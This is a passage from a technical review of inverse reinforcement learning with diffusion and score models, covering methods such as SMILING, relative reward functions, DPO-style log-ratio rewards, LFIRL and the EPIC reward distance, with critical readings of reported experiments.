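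The score network has an easier task than a classifier. Its regression target for a given set of the learner's states doesn't depend on the expert's data. A squared error still measures how far apart the learner's and expert's states are when the two sets don't overlap, whereas a classifier's output reaches an extreme. The squared loss also lets Wu and colleagues refit the network to all past data in each round without the extra regularisation that some classifier methods need for the same guarantee. But the argument for that guarantee treats the score as a freely adjustable function, and a real network's loss is a more complicated function of its weights.

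Wu and colleagues also argue that a score can be a simpler function than a classifier. The score of a Gaussian is linear in the state, but the probability that a state came from one of two Gaussians is not. They tested this on the running cheetah by making both SMILING's score networks and the classifier in the rival method linear. The classifier-based method then learned more slowly and much more erratically, while SMILING continued to learn well. This is useful evidence about the benefit of regression, although it comes from one task and an artificial restriction.

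#### Control results

The main comparison covered six simulated tasks: catching a ball in a cup, making a cheetah run, and four in which a humanoid had to walk, sit, crawl or find its way through a field of poles. Wu and colleagues recorded five expert episodes of 1,000 steps for each task and gave SMILING only the states. They trained every method with five random seeds. They mainly compared SMILING with discriminator actor-critic (DAC), a more data-efficient relative of GAIL, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same network size for both.

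Wu and colleagues report that SMILING matched the expert and outperformed all competing methods on five tasks. On the sitting task, no method reached the expert's level, though SMILING improved fastest. DAC initially learned the cheetah task faster but began to oscillate after 2 million steps. In the humanoid tasks with the tunnel and the poles, DAC's learner collapsed. The count of five is slightly generous, since Wu and colleagues describe SMILING's humanoid as less stable than the expert among the poles.

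The comparison with diffusion classifiers was much less complete. DiffAIL's network weights grew to infinity early in training on all four humanoid tasks, so it produced no results there. Wu and colleagues used the official code and suspect it has a numerical fault that becomes serious when the state has many dimensions. The failed runs therefore don't show how a numerically stable diffusion classifier would have done on the same tasks.

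A later comparison favoured the classifiers. *SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion classifier and uses the same model to generate additional, artificial demonstrations. With one real trajectory per task, it beat both SMILING and DRAIL on the ant, hopper, walker and cheetah. Li and colleagues suggest that SMILING suffers because it optimises the score and the policy separately, which Wu and colleagues consider its strength. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Each group compared its own method with others', and the two groups used mostly different tasks, so the results do not establish that regression or classification is better for imitation in general.

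### Good imitation with the wrong reward

The simulators in these studies have a built-in reward, which the experimenters withhold from the learner during training and use afterwards to score its behaviour. A high score shows that the density-based reward led to good behaviour in that environment, but not that the two rewards are similar.

EBIL's one-dimensional test shows that a method can imitate an expert well without learning a meaningful reward. GAIL eventually imitated the expert about as well as EBIL did, but its final reward had no recognisable relation to the expert's behaviour. AIRL also learned a good policy, but the reward it gave the learner looked inverted. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the entropy term in that reward, and found that the reward looked more reasonable without it.

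Wang and colleagues tried to assess the signal by correlating the learner's total under it with the learner's total under the built-in reward. On four tasks, DiffAIL's correlations were between 97% and 99.6%, while GAIL's ranged from −89% to 97%. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement for DiffAIL and found lower correlations, from 77% to 92%. The correlation covers only the totals of policies that the learner tried, so even when it is near 100%, the signal could give the wrong value to individual steps or to behaviour that never came up in training.

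Outperforming the expert, as DiffAIL's learners did on the cheetah and the ant, does not show that a learner has inferred the expert's aim. A signal that measures resemblance is highest for an exact match, which would earn the same return as the expert. A learner with a higher return has therefore not matched the expert, and there are simpler explanations for its better performance. In the three-place example, the frozen density makes the learner go to A 97% of the time, compared with the expert's 86%. The learner earns an average of 0.94 per trip, compared with the expert's 0.72, because it repeats the expert's most common choice more consistently. Something similar may have happened when EBIL scored 8,988 at balancing a double pendulum and its expert only 6,129, since the most common state in that task is probably also the best one.

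The difference between a resemblance signal and a reward matters most when the environment changes. In Fu and colleagues' altered maze, a density reward would still favour the old route, which the wall now blocks, while the true reward would favour the goal. NEAR's fixed energy could be reused in a more limited sense. Diwan and colleagues used it to reward moving in the expert's style and added a separate reward for reaching a target, and the humanoid walked or ran to the target in that style.

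SMILING can't be reused even in that way without some change. At perfect imitation its cost is zero everywhere, so it gives a new learner no more guidance than GAIL's constant reward. Keeping only the expert's network would bring back the problem of a fixed density with no entropy term. A difference between two models can remain informative after training only if the second model describes fixed, less purposeful behaviour instead of a learner that comes to match the expert.

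## Model comparisons: rewards from the difference between two trained models

Nuti and colleagues compare the expert with a fixed model of ordinary behaviour, so their signal doesn't fade as a learner improves. They train one diffusion model on undirected trajectories and another on the expert's, freeze both, and fit a scalar network to the difference between their scores. They call the result a relative reward function.

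### Fitting a reward to two models

Suppose that undirected gripper positions average 0 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, while the expert's average 3 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Subtracting the baseline's score, −x/4, from the expert's gives

−(x − 3) + x/4 = −0.75(x − 4)

The reward with this slope is −0.375(x − 4)², which peaks at 4 cm. The expert's positions average only 3 cm because, under the method's assumptions, they also reflect the baseline, whose positions are concentrated near 0.

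For whole trajectories, a network ρ learns the reward as follows:

1. Take a recorded trajectory and add noise at a random level.
2. Run both frozen diffusion models on the noisy trajectory and subtract the baseline's output from the expert's.
3. Adjust ρ so that its gradient with respect to the trajectory is closer to this difference.

The method requires no simulator and no learner. Nuti and colleagues also prove a uniqueness result about guidance, which changes what a diffusion model generates by adding a push at each denoising step. Given the same random noise, exactly one push makes the guided baseline reproduce the expert model's entire denoising process, and that push is the difference between the two models' denoising steps. If both scores are exact, the push comes from the gradient of a function ρ that is unique up to a constant at each noise level. With real networks, the difference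 may not be a gradient field, and the gradient of ρ then approximates the nearest one.

This uniqueness holds only for a given pair of models. For example, if the undirected positions had averaged 2 cm instead of 0, the same expert would have appeared to aim for 3.3 cm.

The noise level also affects what ρ means. Without noise, ρ is the return of the trajectory. With noise, it is the logarithm of the average of exp(return) over the clean trajectories that could have produced the noisy one. This is the right quantity for guidance, but a reward for a new agent has to come from the lowest noise level.

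Working with whole trajectories removes one weakness of the action score, though not the problem of islands. Because ρ has gradients with respect to states as well as actions, its unknown offset is a single constant instead of a function of the state.

ρ is the average of a network's outputs over the trajectory, and the reward for a single step is that network's output without noise. The same network has to fit many trajectories, so it can't divide each trajectory's total among the steps arbitrarily. In the experiments, however, the network scored several steps at once: four consecutive state-action pairs in three of the mazes, 64 in the fourth, and whole planned sequences of 4 or 32 steps in the walking and running tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence about rewards for single steps.

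### Finding the goal in a maze

In the maze tests, the agent moved a ball by accelerating it. For each of four mazes, Nuti and colleagues trained a baseline model on journeys between random places and eight expert models, each on journeys to one fixed goal. They fitted 160 rewards, using five random seeds for each of the 32 experts. They mapped each reward by giving each grid cell the average reward of all the stretches of baseline trajectories that passed through it.

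After slight smoothing, the map's peak was within one cell of the true goal in 78% of cases, with almost no difference between simple and complicated mazes. The reported margin of error of about 6 percentage points assumes the 160 results are independent. The five rewards for each expert share a maze and a goal, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

A simple classifier given only a trajectory's reward could tell expert trajectories from baseline ones 84% of the time on average (range 65% to 97%). Neither result shows that the network found a reward rather than a pattern of visits. An expert who always travels to the same place visits it more often than the baseline does, so a map of relative visits would also peak there.

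Training new agents on the inferred rewards is a harder test. Agents trained this way with PPO earned on average 74% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward, while random behaviour earned close to nothing. They earned about 80% as much in the two simpler mazes and 67% in the two larger ones. The new agents used the same mazes as the experts, so the test doesn't show whether the rewards would still work if a wall were moved.

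### Steering weaker models

For a simulated cheetah, hopper and walker, Nuti and colleagues trained the baseline on poor trajectories and the expert model on good ones. They then added the gradient of ρ to the baseline's score during denoising. For comparison, they steered with a classifier with the same architecture, trained to tell the two sets of trajectories apart. A second test applied the same rewards to a better model that had not been used to fit them. Higher scores are better.

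| Model and task | Unsteered | Steered by classifier | Steered by relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, cheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| Weak model, hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
| Weak model, walker | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| Weak model, mean | 27.75 | 27.84 | 32.36 |
| Unseen better model, cheetah | 59.41 | 70.79 | 69.32 |
| Unseen better model, hopper | 58.80 | 59.42 | 64.97 |
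| Unseen better model, walker | 96.12 | 96.75 | 102.05 |
| Unseen better model, mean | 71.44 | 75.65 | 78.78 |

Most of the improvement in the weak model came from the walker. The hopper's gain depended on the strength of the steering and the point at which it stopped. Over the alternative settings, the hopper's average score was 22.32, below the unsteered score.

The weak model's improvement was expected, since the gradient of ρ was fitted to the difference between that model and the expert. It would have moved the weak model towards the expert whether the difference reflected the expert's aims or just its style. The gains in the unseen model are better evidence that the difference reflected the expert's aims, because they show that it was also useful for a model that wasn't used in the fitting.

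The comparison with the classifier tests whether regression improves the inferred values. An ideal classifier's log-odds equal the log of the ratio between the two densities, which is the function ρ approximates. Both methods used fixed data, so neither involved adversarial training. Regression did better in five of the six cases, possibly because expert and poor trajectories hardly overlap, so a classifier can separate them perfectly without learning a useful slope between them.

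### A master's thesis with one diffusion model

Fitting a second diffusion model to the expert requires a lot of expert data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Generative Planning Models in Trajectory Space* (2024), a University College London thesis, uses only the baseline model. It adjusts the reward until the baseline, steered by that reward, generates trajectories similar to the expert's recorded trajectories.

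In a small U-shaped maze, the steered model moved to the correct corner. In a large maze and on the cheetah, steering failed to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Yet in all three environments, the learned reward's total per episode correlated better with the true reward's total than AIRL's did. A reward can therefore rank whole episodes better than AIRL's does and still have a gradient that is useless for steering. Steering in the large maze also failed because the baseline had learned the maze's dynamics badly and the "expert" trajectories were poor.

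### Image generators

The same method can compare models that make no decisions over time. Nuti and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and Safe Stable Diffusion, which has the same network weights but steers its images away from harmful content. They generated images from prompts written to elicit unsafe pictures. The learned reward separated the two models' images with over 90% accuracy. In the examples they inspected, it was high for harmless images and low for violent or hateful ones. This was a favourable test because the two generators differed only in the safety steering.

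A classifier has produced good results with images too. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues train one to distinguish real images from a generator's, and use its log-odds as a reward for improving the generator. To stop the classifier from relying on irrelevant details, they give it only features from a pretrained vision network. Training with this reward reduced one generator's distance from real images, on a standard measure, from 9.38 to 2.62. The classifier stayed fixed while the generator improved, so this method isn't adversarial either.

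Beltran-Velez and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about score differences, which is that a small error in the score can accompany a large error in the property that matters, such as whether a hand looks well formed. They trained a version of Stable Diffusion by reinforcement learning on a reward for image quality, then trained a second version by score matching on the first one's images. The second model's reward levelled off well below the first's. If a diffusion model of an expert fails to capture some of what made the expert successful, subtracting a baseline can't recover it.

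### What the baseline buys and what it costs

The expert and the baseline are subject to the same laws of motion, so the effects of those laws cancel in the ratio of the two densities. Shared habits cancel too. If both groups of demonstrators hold a joystick slightly to the left, the relative reward doesn't favour leftward drift.

Aims shared by the expert and the baseline also cancel out of the relative reward. If 1% of expert trajectories and 1% of baseline trajectories hit a person, the ratio of expert to baseline probability is the same for collisions and safe journeys, so the relative reward contains no penalty for collisions. If the baseline had collided half the time, the inferred penalty would have been 4.6 (at a temperature of 1). Steering the original baseline with the relative reward would be fairly safe because the baseline already avoids people, but a new agent trained on the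 relative reward alone would have no incentive to avoid them.

The baseline must also be at least as varied as the expert. If the undirected gripper positions had a variance of 0.5 instead of 4, the difference between the scores would be x + 3. The reward would then rise without limit as the gripper moved right, although the expert stays near 3 cm. It is easy to generate purposeless behaviour that covers everything the expert might do in a maze, but such behaviour is rarely recorded for tasks like surgery.

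### Language models: a ratio instead of a gradient

A language model picks its next token, a word or part of a word, from a finite list, so there is no gradient with respect to its actions. But the model gives the normalised probability of every token, so subtracting two models' log-probabilities replaces subtracting their scores and integrating the difference.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this ratio in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses that people have compared. DPO starts from the assumption that the ideal model maximises a reward r while paying a penalty β for departing from a reference model. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each response y to a prompt x by exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

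r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains, the unknown last term depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two responses to it. If training doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another, then with β = 0.1 the first has a reward higher by 0.14. The model then predicts that people would prefer it 53% of the time.

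DPO learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations, but it has allowed a direct test of log-ratio rewards. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the log-ratio reward with the usual kind of reward model, which computes a number from the network's internal representation of the response. Both started from the same language models and used the same data and loss. The table shows how often each ranked unseen pairs of responses correctly, averaged over six language models.

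| Training data | Test data | Separate reward output | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar responses | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

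In a simpler experiment, the models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. On paraphrases of those responses, the separate reward output was always right, while the log-ratio was right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the log-ratio's training, in which raising the probability of particular words can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning. An exact formula for the reward therefore doesn't ensure that a trained network gives sensible values for new behaviour.

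They also ruled out the explanation that a log-ratio is inaccurate because the model must be able to generate good responses as well as judge them. On a puzzle about finding a closed route through a network, log-ratio models recognised correct answers 99.3% of the time but never generated one.

### Rewards read from a model's own outputs

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, extract a reward without comparisons or a second model. Ordinary training on text maximises the likelihood of each next token. They show that this also solves a form of the IQ-Learn objective, with the model's logits (its outputs before normalisation) as the soft Q-function. The Bellman equation then gives the reward

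r(s, a) = α · log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where the state s is the text so far and V comes from the logits. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the argument and concludes that the logits are inherently soft Q-functions. That is too strong. Adding the same number to every logit in a state changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so the training data don't determine V. This is the same freedom that Cao and colleagues describe for any soft-optimal policy.

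For a complete response, the values cancel between successive tokens, leaving α times the log-probability of the response plus a term for the prompt. The method therefore gives a higher reward to whichever response is more likely under the model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that treating this reward as a measure of quality requires assuming that the training text came from near-optimal experts.

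Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, the method chose the better response in 70.2% of the pairs in a standard test, compared with 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models. It did much better than that reward model on chat but slightly worse on mathematics, code and safety. Qwen's training had also included human preferences, so the result doesn't show that ordinary text prediction alone produces such a reward. The reward also changed with the prompt. When judging academic responses, the method was right 77% of the time with a prompt about academic preferences and 30% with one about entertainment.

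Li, Xu and colleagues then trained a model specialised in mathematics on its own reward, which raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. As with the frozen densities used for imitation, part of the gain may come from making the most likely choice more consistently. The researchers point out that a second round would add nothing, since the new model is already optimal for the reward, and that the procedure could amplify the model's biases.

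### Choosing a reference for language models

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) use a language model trained on 100,000 demonstrations as the expert and a copy saved halfway through that training as the baseline. The reward for each token is its log-probability under the expert minus its log-probability under the baseline, so it measures how much the second half of training changed that log-probability.

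They used this reward to train four language models further. On one test of following instructions, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new responses to those of the original trained models in 57% to 67% of cases. Without the baseline, the figure was 45% to 51%. Log-probabilities are never positive, so without a baseline every extra token lowers the total and the model learns to give short answers. Adding the value terms from the formula above also lowered the results, usually by 2 to 7 percentage points. The best baseline was a copy of the model from about halfway through training. Earlier copies made the rewards large and noisy, and later ones differed too little from the final model.

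In one worked example, the researchers changed a correct factor of 1.2 in an arithmetic solution to 2.2, and the token reward dropped at the wrong digit. But the parts of a reward may not be sensible even when the total is. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that some log-ratio models learn only whether a complete answer is correct and then have to score unfinished ones. *RFG* (2025) divides the log-ratio exactly for language models that generate text by denoising, but the parts correspond to denoising steps rather than steps in an argument.

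When a language model uses tools or talks to people, the next state depends on their replies as well as on the tokens the model writes. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in this setting, the log-ratio between an optimal model trained by reinforcement learning and its reference model gives the soft advantage, not the reward. An agent that sends a sensible query therefore still scores well for it, even if the reply is unhelpful.

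They tested the ratio on five sets of agent tasks with four families of language models. It was better than measures of the model's confidence and trained reward models at choosing among eight attempts and predicting success. It did nearly as well as a method trained to find the step where a group of agents went wrong. However, they selected the best of several ways to combine the token scores for each task, which may overstate the ratio's performance. The theorem also requires the reference model that reinforcement learning started from, which developers seldom release. The available pairs often consist of a base model and a finished one, so the ratio also includes the effects of any other training in between.

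## Tests against a known reward: recovering reward from a diffusion policy in three stages

Comparing the inferred reward directly with the simulator's built-in reward is a stricter test than scoring a learner's behaviour. Chen and colleagues ran this test on Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning (LFIRL), an algorithm that turns a diffusion policy's score into a reward for every state and action. LFIRL uses no classifier and needs a new agent only to test the finished reward.

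### From a score to a reward

LFIRL uses two fixed datasets, one of the expert's demonstrations and one of trajectories from the reference policy μ, which describes how the expert would act without any preferences. This policy usually acts at random, so someone has to run the robot, or a simulation of it, with random actions before training starts.

In the first stage, a network Q̂(s, a) learns to match the score with its slope. The algorithm adds noise to an expert action to get a noisy action a_k, then reduces the squared difference between these two quantities:

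- the network's slope, ∇ₐQ̂(s, a_k)/α
- the diffusion policy's score at a_k, minus ∇ₐ log μ(a_k|s)

With a uniform reference policy, the subtracted term is zero.

A second penalty applies unless Q̂ is higher at each expert action than at a slightly altered version of it, by at least a margin ξ. The comparison covers only nearby actions, because several quite different actions may be equally good.

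This margin is not part of the maximum-entropy model. For the gripper whose best movement is 1 cm, with Q = −2(a − 1)², a soft-optimal expert will sometimes move 1.5 cm. A movement of 1.4 cm would have been better, but the penalty still requires a higher value for 1.5. The results also depend heavily on the size of the margin. In the simplest maze, agents trained on the recovered reward succeeded 98% of the time with a margin of 1, but 57% with a margin of 0.5 and 61% with a margin of 2. The demonstrations don't determine which margin is right. Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty between 0.5 and 2, with much smaller effects, but did not try zero, so it is unclear how well the score would work alone.

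Next, LFIRL estimates the soft value V. Computing a log-sum-exp over all possible actions is impractical, so a second network V̂ learns it by minimising the average of

exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s))/α

over actions drawn from μ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition that exp(z) must average 1, which holds only when V̂ is the log-sum-exp. Suppose there are two equally likely actions with Q = 2 and Q = 1, and α = 1. At V̂ = 1.5, the average of exp(z) is 1.13, so V̂ has to rise. At 1.62 the average is 1. (The value of 2.31 given earlier for these two actions came from adding the exponentials instead of averaging them.)

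This regression becomes difficult when good actions are rare. If each joint's movement ranges from −1 to 1 and a good action must put every joint within 0.1 of its target, a random action succeeds one time in ten with one joint, but one time in ten million with seven. The largest exponentials dominate the average, and the sample will probably contain none of them.

The second stage adds an offset b(s) to both Q̂ and V̂, then fits V̂ again. The third stage gets the reward from the Bellman equation by subtraction:

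r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

A final network learns this reward from the recorded transitions, after the algorithm has clipped extreme values.

### Every offset gives an equivalent reward

In the earlier example of a room, adding an offset of 3 to both rewards made staying forever the better plan. LFIRL avoids this problem because the offset also appears in the value of the next state:

r_b = Q̂(s, a) + b(s) − γ(V̂(s′) + b(s′)) = r₀ + b(s) − γb(s′)

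where r₀ is the reward with no offset. The added terms are potential-based shaping with Φ = −b. In the room, an offset of 3 now adds 3 to the reward for leaving but only 0.3 to the reward for staying, which leaves the best plan unchanged. The same behaviour is therefore consistent with every choice of b, and more demonstrations from the same environment wouldn't favour one over another.

The cancellation works only if Q̂ and V̂ have the same offset. If V̂ alone is too high by 2 in some state, then with γ = 0.9 every action that leads there gets a reward that is 1.8 too low, and later rewards don't make up the difference. Errors in the value regression are therefore more harmful than a badly chosen offset.

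LFIRL chooses b mainly by minimising the squared rewards. It also requires Q to be zero in states where the episode has ended, and adds a small penalty on b itself. The third stage defines the reward as whatever satisfies the Bellman equation, so every b is consistent with that equation. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that this way of choosing b enforces consistency, which a penalty on b alone might violate. The preference for small rewards is only a convention, but the condition on ended episodes does provide information, since no more reward can be earned in those states.

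The turnstile example shows that this convention can reverse which action has the higher reward. The original reward is −5.1 for leaving (the toll) and −2.8 for each step of waiting, and the expert leaves 90% of the time, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. If we weight the two actions by how often the expert takes them, the smallest equivalent reward is 0.03 for leaving and −2.29 for waiting. This reward produces exactly the expert's behaviour, but it turns the toll into a tiny bonus.

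Methods that don't use a score require the same choice. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) estimate the expert's policy with an ordinary classifier and must also choose a normalisation to get a single reward.

### Why removing the offset still did harm

Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL without b, and it did worse on the evaluated tasks. They conclude that calibrating the offset is necessary for a reliable reward. But shaping doesn't change the best policy, so the drop in performance must come from something the theory leaves out.

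One candidate is the end of the episode, because the first stage fixes only slopes and the network can assign an ended episode any value. Suppose it assigns 30 instead of 0 to being outside the room. Leaving then earns 27 less, and no later reward makes up for it because the episode has ended. With the log-probabilities as the starting reward, the total for leaving becomes −27.1, compared with −23.0 for waiting forever. The offset network prevents this error by setting the final value to zero.

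Large offsets also make training harder. If Q̂ jumps by 100 between neighbouring states for no reason, the reward network has to reproduce those jumps and may miss a real difference of 1. Clipping rewards can also stop the offsets from cancelling. Suppose shaping adds 8 on entering a state and takes away 4 in each of the next two steps. If the algorithm clips rewards at 5, the agent gains 5 and loses 8, so the clipped reward discourages a harmless detour. Even without clipping, an agent with limited training may do badly on a reward whose best policy is correct.

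The measure can also contribute, because shaping changes a trajectory's discounted total by an amount that depends on where the trajectory starts and ends. A classifier that uses these totals to separate good trajectories from bad ones can therefore get worse even though the reward is equivalent. If the total is not discounted, the intermediate shaping terms don't cancel either.

Removing b may also have removed the second round of fitting V̂, and that round could have improved the estimate for reasons unrelated to the offset. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping both rounds and the zero value at the end, but replacing b elsewhere with another smooth function. If the results stayed the same, the particular offset would not matter.

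### Noisy scores in place of clean ones

The main derivation in Chen and colleagues' paper treats the scores of noised and clean actions as equal. The appendix correctly says that they are approximately equal when the noise is small.

If the expert's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the true score changes by −100 per unit of distance from the mean. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.10 and changes the score's slope to −10. The kind of diffusion model that LFIRL uses also shrinks actions towards zero as it adds noise, so at this noise level a mean action of 0.80 moves to 0.76.

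If there were only one noise level, a different temperature would correct the flattened slope. LFIRL, however, draws noise levels at random and trains a single Q̂ that does not receive the level as an input. Let half of the training examples be almost clean and half have noise of 0.3. The score averaged over both halves is

| Distance from the mean | True score | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|
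| 0.1 | −10 | −7.0 |
| 0.3 | −30 | −4.4 |

The true pull towards the mean triples over this distance, while the learned pull weakens, so no choice of temperature can make the two match. In effect, Q̂ learns the log-density of expert actions blurred by a random amount, and therefore understates the penalty for large mistakes.

The blurring helps with the problem of islands, because Q̂ keeps some information from higher noise levels that Ji and colleagues' lowest-noise energy may lose.

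Chen and colleagues measured the effect of noise by raising it to four and eight times their default level. Success fell from 98% to 87% and 68% in the small maze, from 39% to 35% and 25% in the medium one, and from 31% to 29% and 25% in the large one. The results are consistent with the noise distorting Q̂, but they don't show how much distortion remains at the default level.

A non-uniform reference policy adds another mismatch, because LFIRL subtracts the reference's clean score from the expert's noisy one. An expert with no preferences might just follow a reference policy with a standard deviation of 0.1. With noise of 0.3, the subtraction then gives −10 − (−100) = 90 per unit of distance from the expert's usual action, so the expert appears to dislike that action. Adding the same noise to the reference before computing its score would give the correct answer of zero. The mismatch is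 much smaller for a broad reference policy.

Chen and colleagues compared a uniform reference with a Gaussian one, taken from an untrained SAC policy, on three simulated bodies. With the uniform reference, returns were 90% of the expert's on the swimmer, 84% on the walker and 83% on the hopper. With the Gaussian reference, they were 66%, 81% and 94%. The choice of reference affects the recovered reward, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't be made from demonstrations alone.

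### Results on mazes and manipulation tasks

The main tests used three mazes, a kitchen where a robot arm had four subtasks, a simulated hand holding a pen, and Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block. There were 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, 200 each for the pen and Push-T, and 19 for the kitchen. Chen and colleagues compared LFIRL with adversarial and non-adversarial methods, using five runs of each. The table shows the correlation between recovered and true rewards on the same state-action samples. The last column gives the average rank correlation, which measures only how closely the two rewards agree on the order of the samples.

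| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze | Kitchen | Push-T | Pen | Average | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DIFO | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AIRL | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
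| DRAIL | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

LFIRL had the highest correlation on every task except Push-T, where DIFO did better. Maximum-likelihood IRL is the most informative comparison for judging the score, since neither it nor LFIRL is adversarial. LFIRL's correlation is on average 0.08 higher than maximum-likelihood IRL's and 0.11 higher than AIRL's. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so small differences, such as 0.79 against 0.78 on the pen task, mean little.

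For the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues also trained new agents with SAC on the recovered rewards, and report that LFIRL was best or nearly best in most settings. But at the default settings, its agents reached the goal in 98% of attempts in the small maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one. The recovered reward's correlation with the true reward was slightly higher in the large maze than in the small one, so it did not predict whether retraining would work. SAC might perform poorly in a large maze even with the true reward, and training it that way would show how much of the failure came from the recovered reward.

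These new agents also worked in the expert's own environment, where even the log-policy would be an adequate reward.

For Push-T and the pen, the researchers collected equal numbers of good and bad trajectories and checked whether each reward distinguished them. They conclude that LFIRL's reward captures meaningful differences in behaviour. The test was not trivial for every method, since an offline version of maximum-likelihood IRL classified 66% of the pen trajectories correctly but only 43% of the Push-T trajectories, where guessing would give 50%. However, a reward that only measured resemblance to the expert might also pass this test.

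In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with flow matching. A simple formula converts the flow model's output into a score, and the rest of LFIRL stayed the same. With the same number of training epochs, this version generally recovered weaker rewards. The researchers suggest that its score was less accurate. If so, the weaker rewards are due more to the training budget than to flow matching itself, and they show that errors in the generative model carry over to the reward.

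### What a correlation can show

Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, but shaping can. For the two actions at the turnstile, the true rewards are −5.1 and −2.8, and the smallest equivalent rewards are 0.03 and −2.29. The correlation between them is −1, the worst possible, although both rewards produce the same behaviour. A method can therefore get a low correlation even if it recovers an equivalent reward, and its rank in the table may depend partly on which shaping it returns. LFIRL chooses small rewards, which may resemble the simulators' rewards more closely than the shaped rewards from AIRL do.

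The correlation between the recovered and true rewards also varies with the task and the implementation. *IQ-Learn* (2021) reports 0.99 on the hopper, while Chen and colleagues measured between 0.34 and 0.65 for the same algorithm on their tasks.

Comparing total returns instead of single rewards does not solve the problem. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show that if episodes can start in different states, shaping can give the correlation between returns almost any value. A potential that is the same at every starting state does not change the returns relative to one another, but a large one that differs between starting states can dominate both totals and make unrelated rewards look alike.

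### Distances that ignore shaping

Gleave and colleagues designed a measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to remove shaping before comparing rewards. It first replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 5, the first term falls by 5, but subtracting the average reward for leaving s adds 5 back. The other terms cancel the shaping at s′ and any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

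A small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, even in an environment with different dynamics. But the bound is loose. For a reward of constant magnitude, it rules out no possible loss unless the distance is below 1/8, which requires a correlation of about 0.97 after conversion. A correlation of 0.77 would correspond to a distance of 0.34.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the movable-wall maze that Fu and colleagues had used for AIRL. A reward learned by regression on true reward labels had a distance of 0.04 from the true reward, and new agents trained on it did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. AIRL's state-only reward had a distance of 0.57. The learner trained alongside it scored −5.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished AIRL reward scored only −27.3 in the same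 maze. Evaluating only AIRL's own learner would therefore have missed that its reward was unusable for training new agents.

EPIC can also miss serious errors if the sampled transitions cover too narrow a range. The researchers built a reward that was correct everywhere except near one distant place, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.02 on transitions from random movement and less than 0.001 on the expert's, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two. LFIRL's correlations could miss errors for the same reason, since they only cover the states and actions in the sample.

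Drawing states independently creates a different problem, because many of the resulting pairs are impossible transitions, such as a gripper jumping across the room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward may be very inaccurate on these transitions because its training data contained nothing similar. The paper proposes DARD, a distance that accounts for which transitions can occur. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a sample contains too few transitions for EPIC to remove all the shaping.

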